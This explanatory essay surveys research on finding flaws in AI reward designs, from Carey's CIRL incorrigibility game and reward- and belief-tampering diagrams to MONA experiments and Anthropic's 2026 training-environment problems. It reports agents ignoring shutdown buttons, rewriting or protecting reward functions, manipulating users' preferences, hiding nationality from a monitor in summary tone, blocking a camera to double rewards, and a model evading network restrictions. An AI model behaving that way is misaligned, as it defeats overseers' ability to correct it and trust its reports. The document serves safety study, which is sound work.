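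Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, dropped that assumption. In his game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it either earns 2 or loses 50. One agent in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

Whatever the faulty agent learns about θ, it values the risky action at 2 or more, so no order from the human can change its choice. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is about −1.

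Carey then tried several repairs:

| Repair | What the faulty agent does | Result for the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a shutdown button | Ignores it | The game still loses on average |
| Hard-code obedience to the button | Shuts down | The human can earn 0.9 on average |
| Hard-code obedience, but leave a route around the button | Takes the route | The game loses on average again |
| Pay a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a correct agent also does | The game is worth nothing |
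| Pay the agent what it would expect after reaching the button | Avoids the button if that earns it anything extra | Success depends on a trivial gain or loss |

The last repair is a simple form of utility indifference. An agent could earn that small extra amount by, for example, using the button's hardware for something else.

Carey exposed the problem by working through numbers in small decision problems. A causal influence diagram would look the same with the plus sign as with the minus sign. Carey introduced the error himself, so the paper shows what such an error would do but not whether a reviewer would notice it.

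Experts have also disagreed about what counts as a flaw. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Milli and colleagues disagreed with Carey about whether an agent treating shutdown as evidence about rewards is a feature or a bug. An experimenter would have to settle such disputes before marking a reviewer's answer right or wrong.

### Reward tampering and belief tampering

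In one version of the diamond grid, Everitt and colleagues give the agent a reward function that wrongly pays for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the square where its user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. Four designs lead to different behaviour:

| Design | How the agent plans | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
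| Standard | It maximises whatever its reward function will pay, including after changes | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Current function, expecting changes | It scores the future by today's function, but knows that its later self will follow any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | It scores the future by today's function and plans as if that function will never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
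| Direct learning | It maximises what the user really wants and treats corrections as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The second design removes the reason to rewrite the function but gives the agent a reason to protect it. The diagram shows this as a path:

action now → later reward function → later action → later state → score under today's function

In the third design, the planning diagram has no path from the later reward function to the score, so the agent has no reason to influence that function.

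Researchers found the second design's flaw without diagrams. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea of planning by the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, and the argument that agents would protect their reward functions to Stephen Omohundro, who made it in ordinary prose in 2008.

The diagrams helped identify what each solution assumes. One assumption is that the agent's reward function does not directly affect the outside world. This fails if other people can see the reward function, because the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues write that such assumptions "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling". They helped develop the method, but their claim is plausible because each assumption corresponds to an arrow missing from the diagram.

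Their diagrams also treat what the user really wants as fixed. Later work with the same kind of diagram drops this assumption by adding an arrow from the agent's actions to the user's wishes. With that arrow, some designs that had passed the test for reward tampering give the agent a reason for *belief tampering*, which means changing what people believe or want in ways nobody intended.

In a grid with one diamond and three rocks, the direct-learning agent gains as much by persuading the user to want rocks as another agent would by editing its reward function. It does this without changing its own code, and its reward still matches what the user wants at the time.

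An agent that plans with its current reward function but expects that function to change could persuade the user that no correction is needed. An agent that ignores possible changes has no incentive to do this, because its planning diagram has no path from the user's wishes to its score. However, it may behave erratically if its reward function does change.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already raised the general worry that an agent that learns from human corrections may gain by manipulating people into removing restrictions on it.

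One proposed remedy is to penalise an agent for changing a user's preferences, relative to a baseline of what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Ward and colleagues use a twin graph to show that the agent still has an incentive to influence those preferences. It may gain by stopping the user from developing new interests, since any departure from the baseline reduces its reward. A reviewer who read only the stated purpose of the penalty could easily miss this.

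### Testing what a diagram predicts

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a diagram to argue that a training method removes an incentive, then tested this by training agents. They studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, and focused on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect extra reward later.

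Under MONA, training bases the reward for each action only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. Rewards for later actions don't count. Only the overseer's judgement accounts for long-term effects, so the agent has no incentive to learn a long plan that the overseer wouldn't approve of.

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through all later states to later rewards. MONA's diagram cuts those paths, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no control incentives beyond the present step. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of this idea. The proof also shows that MONA leaves in place an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

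They compared the two methods in three settings.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that all had the same answer. For a task such as recognising prime numbers, ten tests with prime inputs would let a program pass by always answering "yes". The MONA model received less reward in training, but its code did better on separate tests.

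The second setting was a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in, earning the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

In the third, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data was built so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

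An AI monitor read every summary and almost never gave a penalty. Reading the transcripts had not revealed the trick, but a counterfactual test of behaviour did. The researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This made the ordinary model's decisions much worse but barely changed the MONA model's.

The experiments also showed that a designer could easily undo the benefit. In one version, a second, frozen model used the summary to make the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the summary's approval. The model in training soon learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. A diagram of this version would contain a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, but a reviewer who relied on the original MONA diagram would not see it.

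MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. For instance, the programming model can still write code that stores the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues designed all three settings to produce the problem that MONA addresses, so the results support the theorem but don't show how often reviewers could rely on such a diagram.

In one run, a sign error rewarded the loan model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The results hardly changed, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. A reviewer could therefore have missed the mistake by looking only at the model's behaviour, but would have had a chance of spotting it in the reward formula.

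### Who found the flaws in small designs

| Design | How its inventors described it | What exposed the flaw | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | Formulas for utility | Algebra and worked examples | A team that included the inventor |
| CIRL | A game between a human and an agent | Small games with a planted error | An outside researcher |
| Planning by the current reward function | An algorithm | A prose argument, then a causal diagram | An outside researcher, then inventors of the diagram method |
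| MONA with approval based on outcomes | A variant of a design analysed with a diagram | Training runs | The inventors |

No single notation accounts for these discoveries. Specialists made them, and several of those specialists had invented the design or the notation. They could also choose which examples to publish. A reviewer with less experience and a deadline might do much worse with the same formulas or diagrams.

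### Rewards made of tests and graders

A large language model may learn from a great many *training environments*, each with a task and a way to score the result. The score often comes from software tests or another AI model. A reviewer has far more to examine than in the small designs, and most of it is code.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes flaws in training environments in unusual detail. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after staff noticed odd outputs. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

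In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. Anthropic found this with tools that summarised several hundred thousand transcripts.

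Anthropic also found that it had accidentally let some rewards depend on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought for Mythos to the reward calculation and had gone unnoticed in two earlier models.

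| Flaw | How Anthropic found it |
| --- | --- |
| Notes to an imaginary reviewer | Model outputs during training |
| Disclaimers that exploited the honesty reward | Model outputs during training |
| Shortcuts through restricted networks | Summaries of training transcripts |
| Problems in over 10% of environments | Review and testing during the freeze, with no breakdown by method |
| Rewards that depended on chains of thought | First sign not stated; staff traced it to incorrect settings |

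People found the first three flaws through behaviour. OpenAI found flaws in its training tasks afterwards, by rereading its models' reasoning and outputs. All four discoveries came from behaviour, and none clearly came from reading a design. But the largest group of flaws, from the April freeze, has no breakdown, and Anthropic was already using automated review of every environment before and during training. Reading designs may therefore have caught many flaws that were never published.

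Behaviour also reveals a flaw only after a model has started to exploit it, while a design review can catch the flaw before any model finds it. A reviewer could in principle have found the chain-of-thought error by tracing the flow of data from the model's reasoning to the reward in a causal diagram. The diagram would have to be drawn from the running code, because a diagram of the intended system would leave out the accidental connection.

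Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to meet an agreed specification. It doesn't mention causal diagrams or temporal logic in its account, and it gives no detection rate for the new process.

Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers dismissed them. A clearer notation might have helped if they had misunderstood the environments, but it would have helped less if they had seen too many false alarms or were in a hurry.

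In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that Anthropic already knew to be hackable. Some were found by monitoring earlier training runs and others through quality reviews. Anthropic doesn't say how many came from each method, although this is one of the few collections of flaws that could show how the two compare.

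In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward, but ordinary evaluations of its behaviour gave little sign of this. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its training environments are sound just because the finished model looks well behaved.

Another experiment began with known exploits. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a 2025 Anthropic report in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour appeared at the same time. The researchers don't explain in the quoted passage how they first found the exploits.

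### Estimating how many flaws remain

Reading transcripts by hand is a poor way to find rare problems. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. Someone who read 100 random transcripts would have had roughly a 5% chance of seeing an attempt, and someone who read 1,000 would have had about a 39% chance. Software can search far more transcripts, but it may miss behaviour that looks innocent, as the monitor in the loan experiment did.

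A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show why it acts. OpenAI warns that a model can act on its beliefs about what a grader will reward without writing them down.

METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and found some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. METR suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected.

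A first search can also miss whole groups of records. After three incidents in which models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic discovered that its search had left out some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents. These were containment failures, not reward flaws, but a count of known reward flaws could be incomplete for the same reason.

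Laboratories could estimate how many flaws they miss by recording which method found each one. Suppose design review finds 40 flaws and monitoring finds 50, including 20 that design review also found. Design review has then caught 40% of the flaws that monitoring found. If it catches the same share of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. The two methods together have found 70, so about 30 remain. The estimate would be too low if some flaws were hard for both methods to find.
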